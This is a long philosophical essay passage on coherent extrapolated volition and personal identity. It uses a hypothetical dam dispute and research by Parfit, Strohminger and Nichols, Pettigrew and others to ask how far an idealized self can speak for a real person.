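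These studies could detect the twins' errors because the people they were modeled on could answer the same questions. Researchers could also build twins of people who are about to attend a deliberative poll, give the twins the briefing materials, and test whether they predict how each person's opinions change over the weekend. Asking participants beforehand what they would want if certain facts turned out to be true could help separate changes of opinion from changes of value. An extrapolation of Carla through fifty more years of growing up can't be checked this way, because the person it describes will never exist.

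## Which changes make someone a different person

Even if we could accurately predict what Carla would want after fifty more years of growing up, we would still have to ask how far those wants were hers. That depends partly on whether her deliberative capacities are tools she uses or part of who she is. If they are tools, a larger vocabulary and a quicker mind are like better glasses, and what she wants after the improvement is still her own wish. But each improvement replaces a little of Carla if those capacities are part of her, even though it was meant to serve her wishes.

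### Connections between earlier and later selves

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), analyzed a person's survival in terms of direct psychological connections. A woman has such a connection with her earlier self when she remembers something she did then, carries out an intention she formed then, or still has a belief, desire or character trait from that time. These connections can be many or few, so connectedness is a matter of degree. Parfit calls connectedness strong when there are at least half as many direct connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next.

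Strong connectedness can't be what makes someone the same individual. Carla at fifty may be strongly connected with Carla at thirty, and Carla at thirty with Carla at ten. Carla at fifty is still the same individual as Carla at ten, even though they have almost nothing in common. Parfit therefore adds psychological continuity, which requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections and so can join two very different people.

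Some invented numbers illustrate how this happens. Suppose Carla's capacity rises from 0.2 in steps of 0.1, and each step preserves 90 percent of her remaining connections. Every step is far above Parfit's threshold. But after *n* steps she keeps 0.9*ⁿ* of her original connections, which is 53 percent after six steps, 48 percent after seven, and 43 percent after eight, when she reaches Ana's level. She is then continuous with the woman who started but no longer strongly connected with her. If the ceiling is the AI's level, 10 on the same scale, Carla needs 98 steps and Ana needs 90, and each keeps less than one connection in ten thousand. Real connections don't disappear at a constant rate, and some memories last a lifetime, but improving people gradually still doesn't ensure that they end up similar to how they began.

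Parfit concluded that we have reason to care about connectedness and continuity, but not about identity in itself. In one of his examples, a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that he can't revoke without his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as somebody else.

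The later man will have the young man's memories, body and marriage. The young man still denies that the later man can release his wife from the promise, because his ideals matter more to him than these other connections. Carla could take the same view of her love of the river. A simple count of connections would miss what both of them care about, since it would give a lost ideal the same weight as a forgotten telephone number.

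### The same individual with a different story

DeGrazia (2005) argues in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* that people who worry about enhancement often confuse numerical identity with what he calls narrative identity. Narrative identity is a person's conception of herself, including her central values, the story she tells of her life, and the people, activities and roles she identifies with. When a man in a midlife crisis asks who he is, he is asking about his narrative identity.

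DeGrazia thinks it highly implausible that improving someone's mental abilities would produce a numerically different individual. On a biological view of identity, the same organism survives. On a psychological view, she would remember her life before the change and keep most of her intentions and attitudes. This is convincing for his own examples, such as an academic who wants a better memory and a little less need for sleep. But a mind raised to an AI's level might not keep most of its old attitudes. (Some psychological theories would still count it as the same individual, because they require only that a basic capacity such as consciousness continue.)

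Confusing narrative identity with numerical identity makes a bad argument look good. The argument is that a technology alters people's identity, that altering a person's identity is very serious, and that the technology is therefore very serious. The first claim is true of narrative identity, but the second is obvious only for numerical identity. Sinclair's fear of strangers moving in, like the protest of Rosati's imagined woman, makes more sense as a claim about narrative identity, but then we would still need a reason why that kind of change is bad.

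DeGrazia considers whether any trait, such as personality, intelligence or gender, is so central that nobody should alter it, and he finds no reason to think so. Nobody objects when parents use preschool and educational games to make their children more intelligent, or when retired people do crosswords to stay sharp. He allows that being an intellectual or a humanitarian may be central to someone's story, but he denies that this makes the trait wrong to alter.

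However, DeGrazia assumes throughout that the person freely consents to the change. His character Chris chooses, after years of psychotherapy, to take an antidepressant to become more outgoing, and he will live with the result. Carla hasn't asked anyone to consult a cleverer version of her. DeGrazia defends people who want to remake themselves, so his argument doesn't support remaking Carla, even in a model, and then acting on the new version's wishes.

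### Losing a conscience and losing a memory

Psychologists have tested which connections other people weigh most when judging whether someone is still the same person. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with Americans. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident in 2049. Depending on the version, the recipient thinks and acts as Jim did before, can't recognize objects, has lost his memories, has lost all his desires, or has lost his moral conscience. Participants rated their agreement that the recipient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

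The average rating was 2.3 when Jim's mind hadn't changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Losing his conscience made the largest difference, but 4 was the neutral point, so the average participant only leaned toward saying that he was no longer Jim.

In the second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one of 62 traits, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 percent. Moral traits averaged 61 percent, personality 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Among memories, losing cherished ones of time with one's parents scored 53, while losing those of commuting to work scored 22.

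Two more experiments, with 318 and 118 people, asked which traits would travel with a soul into a new body or survive reincarnation. Moral traits again came first, whether or not participants believed in souls. In the reincarnation experiment, participants had to choose between two traits at a time. They picked honesty in 89 percent of the trials that included it, intelligence in 38 percent and assertiveness in about 20 percent.

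The last experiment is the most useful here because it tested ordinary changes. Its 79 participants imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when he was 25, and rated how much each change in him had altered his true self.

| Change in the friend | Average alteration of his true self |
|---|---|
| Racist | 74% |
| Forgiving | 62% |
| Empathetic | 58% |
| Shy | 48% |
| Worse attention span | 45% |
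| Better at planning ahead | 39% |
| Knows the meaning of more words | 34% |
| Better at multitasking | 32% |

Judging by these figures, reasoning skill and articulacy are more like tools than moral traits are. But they are not just tools, since participants thought a bigger vocabulary altered the friend's true self by about a third. Participants also rated one modest change at a time, whereas CEV would change all of these capacities together, and by far more than forty years of ordinary life would.

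According to the project summary *Investigating the Moral Self*, later work found that moral change makes someone seem like a different person more than memory loss does, whether the change is for better or worse. The priority of moral traits shrinks or disappears among people who score high on a measure of psychopathy, so it depends partly on who is judging. Other researchers have found the basic pattern in children aged eight to ten.

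Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) separated moral beliefs that almost everyone shares, such as beliefs about murder, from controversial ones, such as beliefs about abortion. Participants thought a change in the shared beliefs, or in memories, would alter identity more than a change in the controversial ones. Changing one's opinion about a dam is more like changing one's opinion about abortion than coming to accept murder. So if learning moved Carla from −0.8 to 0 and changed nothing else, most people would probably still consider her the same person.

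### Families who watched someone change

Real cases give better evidence than stories about transplants and souls. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 relatives and friends of patients through online support groups. Most were spouses, and most saw the patient every day. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

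Participants described how the patient's symptoms and traits had changed and answered questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. On a scale from 0 (superficial changes) to 100 (changes that fundamentally altered who the person was), the average was 54 for ALS, 75 for Alzheimer's disease and 81 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so overall severity doesn't explain the differences.

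Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the separate effect of each kind of change across all the patients. When moral change was greater by one standard deviation, perceived identity change was greater by 0.73 standard deviations. Neither memory loss nor change in a group of less moral traits that included intelligence, curiosity and imagination had a measurable effect. Loss of language had a small effect, 0.15, though it didn't appear in separate analyses of the Alzheimer's and frontotemporal patients. That effect is still interesting because it concerns articulacy, and people may find it harder to recognize someone who can no longer tell them what he thinks.

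One weakness is that the same person rated both the moral change and the change of identity, so a wife who feels that her husband is no longer the same person may describe him as less kind for that reason. The changes also came from diseases that damage the brain, and a gain in intelligence might not simply have the opposite effect of a loss.

A more basic limit is that nobody asked the patients. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that competence may matter more when people judge their own identity than when they judge someone else's. Ana's friends may love her for her loyalty, while she thinks of herself mainly as someone who can win an argument. Any judgment of what she would lose should surely take her view of herself into account.

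### Traits people would not take a pill to improve

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, came closer to this first-person question. In four studies, they asked healthy young people about taking drugs to improve their own traits, and found them much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to themselves. Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues report in *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (2014) that one of the studies was an online survey in which 357 American students rated 19 traits. Carter adds in *Putting a Price on Empathy* (2015) that 13 percent were willing to enhance their empathy and 9 percent their kindness, the lowest figures for any of the traits.

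The full ranking, which Mind Hacks published in *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), places some deliberative capacities, including rote memory, math ability and concentration, in the less fundamental half. Another, self-confidence, is third from the top, just below empathy and kindness. The result was similar in Strohminger and Nichols's pill experiment, where removing shyness scored 57 percent, the same as removing virtuousness.

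This is a problem for anyone who wants to equalize a real discussion by training people. Some of the silent participants in Ballangé's study lacked confidence as well as knowledge, and a course that made them bold might change them more than one that taught them the facts. CEV avoids this problem because it doesn't require shy people to speak up.

But it isn't clear that the students refused the kindness pill to protect who they were. They may have thought they were already kind enough, which Carter mentions as a likely obstacle to voluntary moral enhancement. Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin surveyed about 800 people online and, according to the British Psychological Society, found that they were less interested in becoming more honest, compassionate or fair than in improving traits with no moral importance. Some students may also just dislike pills. *What drives public attitudes towards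 moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an American experiment in which 293 people read about a 13-year-old bully who was offered either a pill or a video game to increase his empathy. The participants disapproved of medical means of moral improvement but were open to other means. A dislike of pills would not be a reason to object to an education that happens only in a computer model.

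Riis and colleagues also found that wording made a large difference. When an advertisement said a drug would enable a person's fundamental self rather than enhance it, people became more interested in improving a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to improve less fundamental ones. The fundamental trait tested was comfort in meeting new people, so the result may not extend to kindness. But Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" presents a change of character much as the advertisement did, as bringing out a self that is already there, so people might accept the change because of the wording.

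### Faster thought and better character

If moral traits matter most to identity, "thought faster" seems less likely to make someone a different person than "were more the people we wished we were." The first changes abilities that most participants considered less central to the self, while the second can change moral traits directly. These experiments suggest that removing Fred's hatred of Steve would change who he is more than doubling his thinking speed would.

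But Fred supports the change that is riskier by the experimental measure. He wants to be rid of his hatred, and he has never said that he wants to think faster. A wish to change is closer than silence to the consent that DeGrazia requires.

Faster thought may also change moral traits. Good Good Good's *No more 'heart vs. head'* reports empathy and reasoning scores for organ donors, effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and others. On average, the organ donors scored higher on empathy and the effective altruists on reflective reasoning. Across all participants, people who scored higher on either trait tended to extend their help further beyond their own circle.

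This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that reflection makes people impartial. Yudkowsky's "thought faster" includes what the study called "reasoning", even though that meant slowing down to think things through.

Suppose a year of extra thought did make Carla more impartial. She might come to care as much about cheaper electricity for strangers in the city as about similar benefits for her neighbors, and support the dam for that reason. Although nobody had edited her character, her neighbors might say that the Carla they knew would never have abandoned them, while a moral philosopher might say that she had matured. We would have to examine Carla afterward to know whether "thought faster" had left her moral traits unchanged, even if we knew that the AI had altered only her speed.

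### Judging identity or approving of the result

The disagreement between Carla's neighbors and the philosopher may be more about the dam than about Carla. In their 2014 paper *Value Judgments and the True Self*, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they consider good than in behavior they consider bad. Observers tend to say that a neglectful father who becomes devoted to his children has revealed his real self, but that a devoted father who becomes neglectful has lost touch with it. These judgments also depended on the observers' own moral values, so people with different politics could disagree about which change revealed the real person.

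Whether a change is for the better or worse also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. In 2015, the philosopher Kevin Tobia varied the story of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railroad foreman whose character changed after an iron rod went through his skull. People were more inclined to say that Gage was no longer the same person when he became cruel than when he became kind, although the two changes were equally large.

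Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2018 that people in Colombia, Russia and Singapore also believed in a morally good true self, as did Americans with a low opinion of humanity. But a widely shared belief can still be a bias. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* cites evidence that people see many nonhuman things as essentially good as well. If so, people may believe the true self is good because they tend to assume that things have a good essence, rather than because of anything they have discovered about each other.

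The danger for CEV is that people's judgments about identity will seem to confirm what they already favor. If Ana likes the dam, she may see the improved Carla as the real Carla, freed from her fears. Someone who loves the valley may see the same woman as corrupted. Neither can use that impression to settle whether the improvement went too far, because it came from their view of the result.

But the objection doesn't explain all the evidence. In the reincarnation experiment, participants picked compassion more often than intelligence, although earlier research had found that people consider intelligence more desirable. The families of Alzheimer's patients surely didn't welcome the loss of memory, yet it had no measurable effect on whether the patient seemed like the same person. Approval seems to influence which moral changes people accept as authentic, but it doesn't explain why they treat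 moral traits as more central to identity than memory or attention.

Strohminger and Nichols's explanation is that people keep track of individuals partly to know whom they can trust and cooperate with, and moral traits are the best guide. On this account, someone who says that Jim is no longer Jim may mean something close to "I can't count on him as I used to." That is important to notice in a husband or a friend, but it doesn't determine who may speak for him.

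Among the families in the 2015 study, a woman whose husband has ALS may see him as the same man she married, but she can't refuse an operation for him while he can answer for himself. A man with frontotemporal dementia may seem like a stranger to his wife, but his doctors should still find out what he wants. Likewise, even if a survey found that nearly everyone regarded the improved Carla as the true one, the actual Carla would still have said no to the dam.

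Carla's own intuitions are evidence about her wishes that an observer's opinion of her true self can't supply. When the young Russian says that his ideals are essential to him, he is telling his wife what he cares about most, and she doesn't need a theory of identity to take him seriously. Carla could likewise say that she would accept a version of herself who knew more hydrology, but not one who had stopped loving the river. This doesn't prove that a Carla who had stopped loving the river would be someone else, and Carla may change her mind, as the Russian feared he would. Still, someone can collect this evidence now, before anyone improves her capacities.

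## Rules for where improvement should stop

Carla can say which changes to herself she would accept, but most people have never considered the question, and nobody can answer it for changes they can't yet imagine. Anyone who wants to act on improved wishes therefore needs a general rule for where the improvement should stop. Ideally, the rule would let people improve enough to have an equal voice, but not so much that someone else ends up speaking for them. Whoever applies the rule may also gain a good deal of power.

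### Warnings from a distant self

Yudkowsky measured the distance between an extrapolated wish and a person's actual decision partly by how hard the wish would be to explain. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, the person would agree only after extended education and argument, though the wish would seem obvious afterward. At long distance, the person would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible" rather than outrageous. Fred's switch to box B is a short-distance wish. His wish to spare Steve is at medium distance, although Yudkowsky suspected that people used to modifying themselves would call it short.

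Yudkowsky proposed that wishes should lose influence as they become more distant, with no cutoff. He also proposed that wishes to bring something about should lose influence faster than wishes to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our very distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

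A distant Carla who had come to favor the dam would therefore have little influence, because she would be asking for something specific. If she found that the dam would poison the valley's wells, her warning would count for much more, even if the actual Carla couldn't follow the chemistry. This compromise is appealing because it protects people from dangers that only a much better-informed version of them could see, without letting that version plan their lives. But it works best when there are many options. If the group can only build the dam or leave the river alone, ruling out one option is the same as choosing the other.

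Yudkowsky also gave less weight to "muddled" opposition, meaning opposition that is inconsistent or self-contradictory, and more weight to wishes backed by strong emotion or a settled philosophy. He thought a strong, consistent preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 percent. Extrapolation may clear up much of the muddle. Where it doesn't, someone with a systematic view will count for more than someone who sometimes wants the jobs and sometimes can't bear to lose the river, which restores part of the advantage that articulate people have in a meeting.

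The AI would apply the rule, and if its predictions became too chaotic, it would call a programmer, leave the problem pending or shut down. But before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky withdrew the influence rules as a firm part of the starting procedure, because he worried they would make it too hard for humanity to agree on replacing the programmers' first attempt with something better. He would let people's medium-distance selves decide whether to trust wishes that nobody today could understand. He wrote that he could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want "a comprehensible reason" for doing so.

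### Advice that someone could justify to her

Shemmer's rule is that however wise an adviser is, the actual person, or someone she has good reason to trust, must be able in principle to understand the justification for the advice. This rule excluded the better film in the Bond example.

Shemmer works out what advice this still allows. Suppose a man is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin. An adviser may tell him to stop, because the man already wants to live and someone could show him what is in the glass. But suppose the man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his adviser has discovered vanilla. Recommending vanilla doesn't serve any aim the man already has. The adviser could say that vanilla gives a delight the man has felt before and wants to feel again, but nobody could check that the two feelings are alike. The adviser's own tastes will also keep changing, since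 even a fully informed person learns something by living for another moment. Shemmer concludes that stable advice has to combine goals the person has, or has good reason to adopt, with information that other people could in principle verify.

This rule protects Carla well. It allows her adviser to tell her that the village is safe, and it allows a cousin who surveys land to read the reservoir map for her if she can't, but it forbids the adviser to tell her that the river matters less than she thinks.

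However, it would also protect a bigot. Shemmer imagines a man who hates gay people and is advised by a better-informed version of himself, who has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay person. The adviser now respects gay people, wants to move to San Francisco, and believes that prejudice is keeping the actual man from being happy. Most readers would agree with the adviser, but the actual man would conclude that he was bewitched or out of his mind, and would distrust anyone who took his side. The adviser therefore can't recommend the change. Shemmer uses the case to test a theory of well-being, not to recommend a policy, but the result would be just as troubling if it were one. People whose friends share their mistakes would learn very little from their advisers, far less than people with open minds and well-informed friends.

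Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, gives the ideal self more weight, but only for a while. He discusses Mr. R., a 42-year-old father of three who is paralyzed and dependent on a ventilator after falling from a horse. A few days after the accident, Mr. R. asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator, though two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. Ben-Moshe thinks the doctors can more easily justify refusing if Mr. R. could come to recognize the authority of his true or ideal self by deliberating, and not only through a nonrational conversion or a blow to the head. If he still wants to die after long discussion, the doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. In the meantime, Ben-Moshe would require them to keep explaining their refusal to people who can hold them accountable.

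On this approach, a protest can be a reason to wait, but others can't overrule it indefinitely. The group might postpone its decision on the dam while someone goes through the engineer's report with Carla. If she still objected after a fair opportunity to consider the report, they would have to stop telling her what she really wants. It is hard to say how much opportunity is fair, because she could always deliberate more, for example by studying hydrology for ten years.

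### Moderate idealization in politics

Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what entitles a government to force people to obey a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, one group of theorists holds that a coercive law is justified only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. This gives each person something like a veto. Suppose the government needs a new law to move forty families out of the valley. If Carla has no sufficient reason to endorse it, the law is unjustified, even if she is badly outnumbered and has never managed to explain her objection.

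The theorists then have to decide what reasons she has. If they simply asked people, a false belief about vaccines could defeat a good vaccination law. According to *Scientific Facts in the Space of Public Reason*, a doctoral dissertation on vaccine policy, they idealize people's beliefs to avoid such results.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus counted a reason as justifying if it would remain stable under sustained criticism and new information. He wanted to judge people's beliefs by their own standards of evidence, and he meant to idealize people only moderately. If Carla's standards would lead her to give up her belief about the flood, the belief gives her no reason to reject the law, whether or not she admits it. But her love of the river would still give her a reason if it survived criticism by her own standards.

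Enoch (2015), in *Against Public Reason*, and Nicholas Wolterstorff object that idealization fails to respect actual people, because it lets a government force them to obey laws they reject. Carla may take little comfort in knowing that a better-informed version of her would have agreed. As the standard becomes more demanding, fewer real people meet it, until hardly anyone is left in the public that supposedly accepts the law. The history of the idea supports the objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, social contract theorists moved from actual to hypothetical consent because they wanted to legitimize uses of power that people did not in fact want.

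The philosopher Kevin Vallier accepts only moderate idealization. Radical idealization is based on what people would accept with full information and greatly improved reasoning, whereas moderate idealization assumes only adequate information and better inferences. Vallier argues in *In Defense of Idealization in Public Reason* that the moderate form can survive Enoch's objection on two conditions. The standards of rationality and information must come from the present commitments of a large majority of the public, and theorists may not use those standards to attribute reasons to citizens that differ too much from the citizens' actual commitments.

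Vallier also lets people have different reasons. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that others must be able to see your reasons as reasons by your own standards. Ana must be able to see why the river gives Carla a reason to object, given what Carla values, but she doesn't have to love the river herself.

Of the rules discussed so far, moderate idealization does most to separate having a say from being good at speaking. But it lets the majority's commitments determine what counts as better reasoning. This may disadvantage the people Sinclair wrote about, because the majority has often treated their ways of thinking as defects. Moderate idealization also can't be expected to give a single answer. Several laws may pass the test, and the public will then need another way to choose among them. If it chooses by discussion, articulate people regain their advantage.

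### A chain of approved steps

Instead of a fixed limit, each version of a person could decide whether to approve the next improvement. CEV includes something similar, because it extrapolates people's wishes as they would want someone to extrapolate them. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagined where this might take him:

1. Armstrong wants to be more altruistic, so his next version values other people more.
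2. The second Armstrong wants to go further. He makes himself care perfectly impartially about human beings and cares more about animals.
3. The third sees no good reason to put humans above animals, and decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
4. The fourth worries that sentience has no clear boundary, and extends his concern to every living thing.
5. The fifth notices that viruses blur the line between living and nonliving things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
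6. The sixth finds some art and beauty in everything, so he values everything.
7. The seventh is horrified that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world without change.

Each version of Armstrong approves of the change he makes, but the first Armstrong rejects the final result. As in Parfit's chains, a series of close connections joins two people who have very little in common. Armstrong doesn't think the last version's values are any better for having grown out of his own, since he thinks torture could make him accept any values. If someone points out that his own wishes would lead him there, he replies that he will have to change the path. He might have to give up becoming more altruistic, leave his motives alone, or learn less. He claims only that such a drift could happen.

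Some of the steps are bad arguments, and a more intelligent Armstrong might notice this. One commenter points out that the fifth version's decision to value everything worthwhile is circular. Another compares Armstrong to an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for Black people because women might be next. The comparison is fair, because disliking an argument's conclusion doesn't show that the argument is wrong. But the eighteenth-century man would have been mistaken even if he had examined every step, so the comparison doesn't help us decide which chains of argument to trust.

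In a comment, Yudkowsky imagines showing the chain to a young AI as an example of what CEV shouldn't do. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another commenter's continuation, the programmer admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks the AI for a little more intelligence, and the AI asks for a general rule for deciding which upgrades are safe. People may need an upgrade to judge which upgrades are safe, but they would already need that judgment to accept the upgrade safely. Other commenters disagree about which steps to forbid even in this short chain. One would forbid the first step because "more altruism" is too vague to protect anybody's values, while another would forbid only the last.

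One simple remedy is to let the present person see the whole chain of improvements in advance and refuse to start if the end looks bad. Another commenter objects that a deeply racist person would then never accept a non-racist version of his values. The commenter suggests allowing only two or three steps at first and letting the improved person raise or lower the number later. This seems sensible, although the improved person may restart the drift by raising the limit.

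Armstrong proposes a test of the whole procedure. If ten trillion different moral starting points led to only a thousand end points, he would conclude that the procedure was determining the outcome more than people's original values were. A commenter replies that many good procedures have far fewer end points than starting points. For example, nothing has gone wrong if a million people with different guesses all agree about the diamond after looking inside Fred's boxes.

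The AI could also send one person through many different courses of improvement, as with Bostrom's parliament of selves. If a hundred courses gave Carla a hundred different opinions of the river, and everyone else who took each course came to share the opinion it gave her, then the choice of course would determine their opinions. The AI could run both comparisons without knowing which values are correct.

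### Dividing authority among a person's selves

The rules so far assume that either the actual self or an improved self has the final say. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) suggests sharing it. It considers Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so the conservation job, which leaves some room for self-direction, would suit her well, while police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their work, so if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and she may end up fitting that job slightly better than she would have fitted the other. It isn't obvious whether she should choose by her present values or by the values the job would give her.

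Waiting to see whether she is glad afterward doesn't settle the question. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she'll keep her present standards and wish she had. In later work on nudges (attempts to steer people's choices), Pettigrew considers people who approve of a nudge afterward only because it changed their values. Armstrong's chain has the same weakness, because each new version judges the last change by values that the change helped to produce.

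Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and taking a weighted average of what they value. In a University of Bristol project description, he compares this to combining many climate scientists' judgments into one estimate of future sea level. He devotes the second half of the book to how much weight each self should get.

His selves are ones that a person has been, is or may become. The idealized Carla will never exist or have to live beside the reservoir, so she may have a weaker claim than a real future self. But we can extend the method to her. Suppose *k* is 1 and each person's actual and idealized selves get equal weight. Ana remains at +0.6, Ben is halfway between +0.2 and +0.6, at +0.4, and Carla is halfway between −0.8 and 0, at −0.4. The group's position is +0.2, compared with +0.4 if only the idealized selves count. If the idealized selves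 have a share *w* of the authority, the group's position is 0.4*w*, so whoever sets the weights can choose any result between 0 and +0.4.

Equal weights also offer less protection when the idealized selves are very extreme. If everyone's capacity rises to 10, the idealized selves alone would put the group at +9.4, and an equal division would still leave it at +4.7. The result would return to +0.2 only if the idealized selves had about 2 percent of the authority. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare the values of different selves on one scale, and an AI would need an answer to apply his rule.

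One option is to give an idealized self less weight the less closely it is connected with the actual self. Suppose, as before, that each increase of 0.1 in capacity preserves 90 percent of a person's remaining psychological connections. Ben would keep 66 percent of his connections in reaching Ana's level, and Carla would keep 43 percent. Let the actual self have a weight of 1 and the idealized self a weight equal to the share of connections it keeps. Ben's idealized self then has about 40 percent of the authority over his position, and Carla's has about 30 percent over hers. The group ends up at +0.13. This rule takes account of the greater change in Carla, but it gives her idealized self less authority because she needed more improvement.

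People could also set their own weights. However, some of the silent participants in Ballangé's study felt they had no right to speak. If asked to divide authority between themselves and a brilliant version of themselves, they might give all of it away, while a confident person with the same abilities would keep most of it. It may be safer to use the idea more modestly, as with Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care slightly more about frivolity. He can give a slightly more frivolous version of himself some influence without giving that version full authority.

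### Less improvement for those who start with least

We can compare the rules by applying them to the dam example at *k* = 1, with equal votes. As before, suppose that 0.3 of Carla's change comes from learning that the village is safe and the rest from her new enthusiasm for engineering, and that Ben's change divides in the same proportion. Suppose also that the more cautious rules allow only change that comes from learning facts.

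| Rule | Carla's position | Group's position | Who applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | −0.8 | 0 | Nobody |
| Short distance only | −0.5 | +0.15 | The AI |
| Advice she or someone she trusts could accept | −0.5 | +0.15 | The adviser |
| Moderate idealization | −0.5 | No justified law | Theorists or officials |
| Equal weight for both selves | −0.4 | +0.2 | Whoever sets the weights |
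| A chain of approved steps | 0 | +0.4 | Each successive self |

The cautious rules look good here only because we assumed that Carla could follow the explanation about the village. Short distance depends on what she would readily agree with, and Shemmer's rule depends on what she or someone she trusts could understand. Because both rules start from a person's present understanding, they allow the least improvement to people who understand least, unless someone else can help them.

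Suppose an explanation can raise a person's capacity by at most half, and no higher than Ana's level. Ben goes from 0.6 to 0.9, which closes three quarters of his shortfall. Carla goes from 0.2 to 0.3, which closes only an eighth of hers. With *k* at 1, Ben now supports the dam at +0.5 and Carla opposes it at −0.7. If the three then discuss it, with each view weighted by capacity, the group's position is (1.0 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 2.2, or about +0.38. Unequal voice gave +0.31 before anyone learned anything. Under this rule Carla stays fairly close to who she was, but the group moves further from the position equal voices would have given.

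Repeating the procedure would fix this. Carla would go from 0.3 to 0.45, then to about 0.68, and would reach Ana's level on the fourth step. But four steps, each acceptable to the Carla who takes it, form a chain like Armstrong's. Much of the inequality therefore remains if the rule refers only to today's Carla. Applying the rule to each new Carla can remove the inequality but may lose today's Carla. Stopping after two or three steps would leave some inequality and some risk of losing her.

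Better support makes the choice less severe. How hard something is to explain depends on the teacher as well as the pupil, so a patient teacher with a good model of the valley may turn a medium-distance conclusion into a short-distance one. The group could spend far more time on Carla than on Ben and help her find an engineer she has reason to trust. Equal votes would also keep her lower capacity from directly reducing her influence. Even with both remedies, we would still have to decide what to do about a wish that she couldn't understand however well someone explained it.

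### No final authority

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any rule could identify the one version of a person with authority over the rest. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing among tiny machines. This being can't explain why, beyond saying that the result is a little like happiness. Carlsmith would rather create a field of happy puppies, which the being calls a ridiculous mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the procedure that produced the being, but that gives him a reason to listen only if he trusts the procedure.

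He considers several ways to show that a procedure deserves this trust. Giving someone full information can correct mistakes about how to get what they want, but it may not resolve conflicts among their values, and the order in which they learn things may affect what they conclude. If we also require empathy or a calm mood, we have to explain why empathy is better than detachment or calm is better than excitement, and that explanation already takes a position on what matters.

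We could instead use the procedure that the actual person prefers, but people are often as torn about how to settle their values as they are about the values themselves, and they could be mistaken about which procedure to use. Asking which procedure the idealized person would prefer is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. The idealized person's approval is also too easy a test to pass, because a brainwashed person may sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

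This argument assumes there is no independent fact about what a person ought to value. Someone who believes in such facts could judge a procedure by how reliably it finds them, though they would still need some way to check. Carlsmith also allows that many procedures might give similar results. Even if they don't, he thinks nearly all of his possible improved selves might reject some of his plans, and that this would be good evidence of a mistake. That supports Yudkowsky's greater trust in distant warnings, since selves who want very different things may still agree about what to avoid.

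When the improved selves disagree, Carlsmith treats them as possible advisers and thinks he has to choose which to follow. That choice partly determines who he will be, rather than simply uncovering a self that was already there. Even if every procedure led to the same improved self, he could still refuse to follow it. Shemmer's bigot could refuse too, and if his prejudice harms other people, they would need a different argument for restraining him.

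For Carla, this suggests that a helper should show her several versions of herself, including one who stayed in the valley and one who became an engineer, and explain how each came to her opinion. She might believe the engineer about the flood but ignore her about the river. Making that choice takes some of the understanding and confidence Carla lacks, so she would need help with it. Someone like Sesha can't make that choice at all, so the people who care for her would have to decide which changes to allow without being able to ask her.
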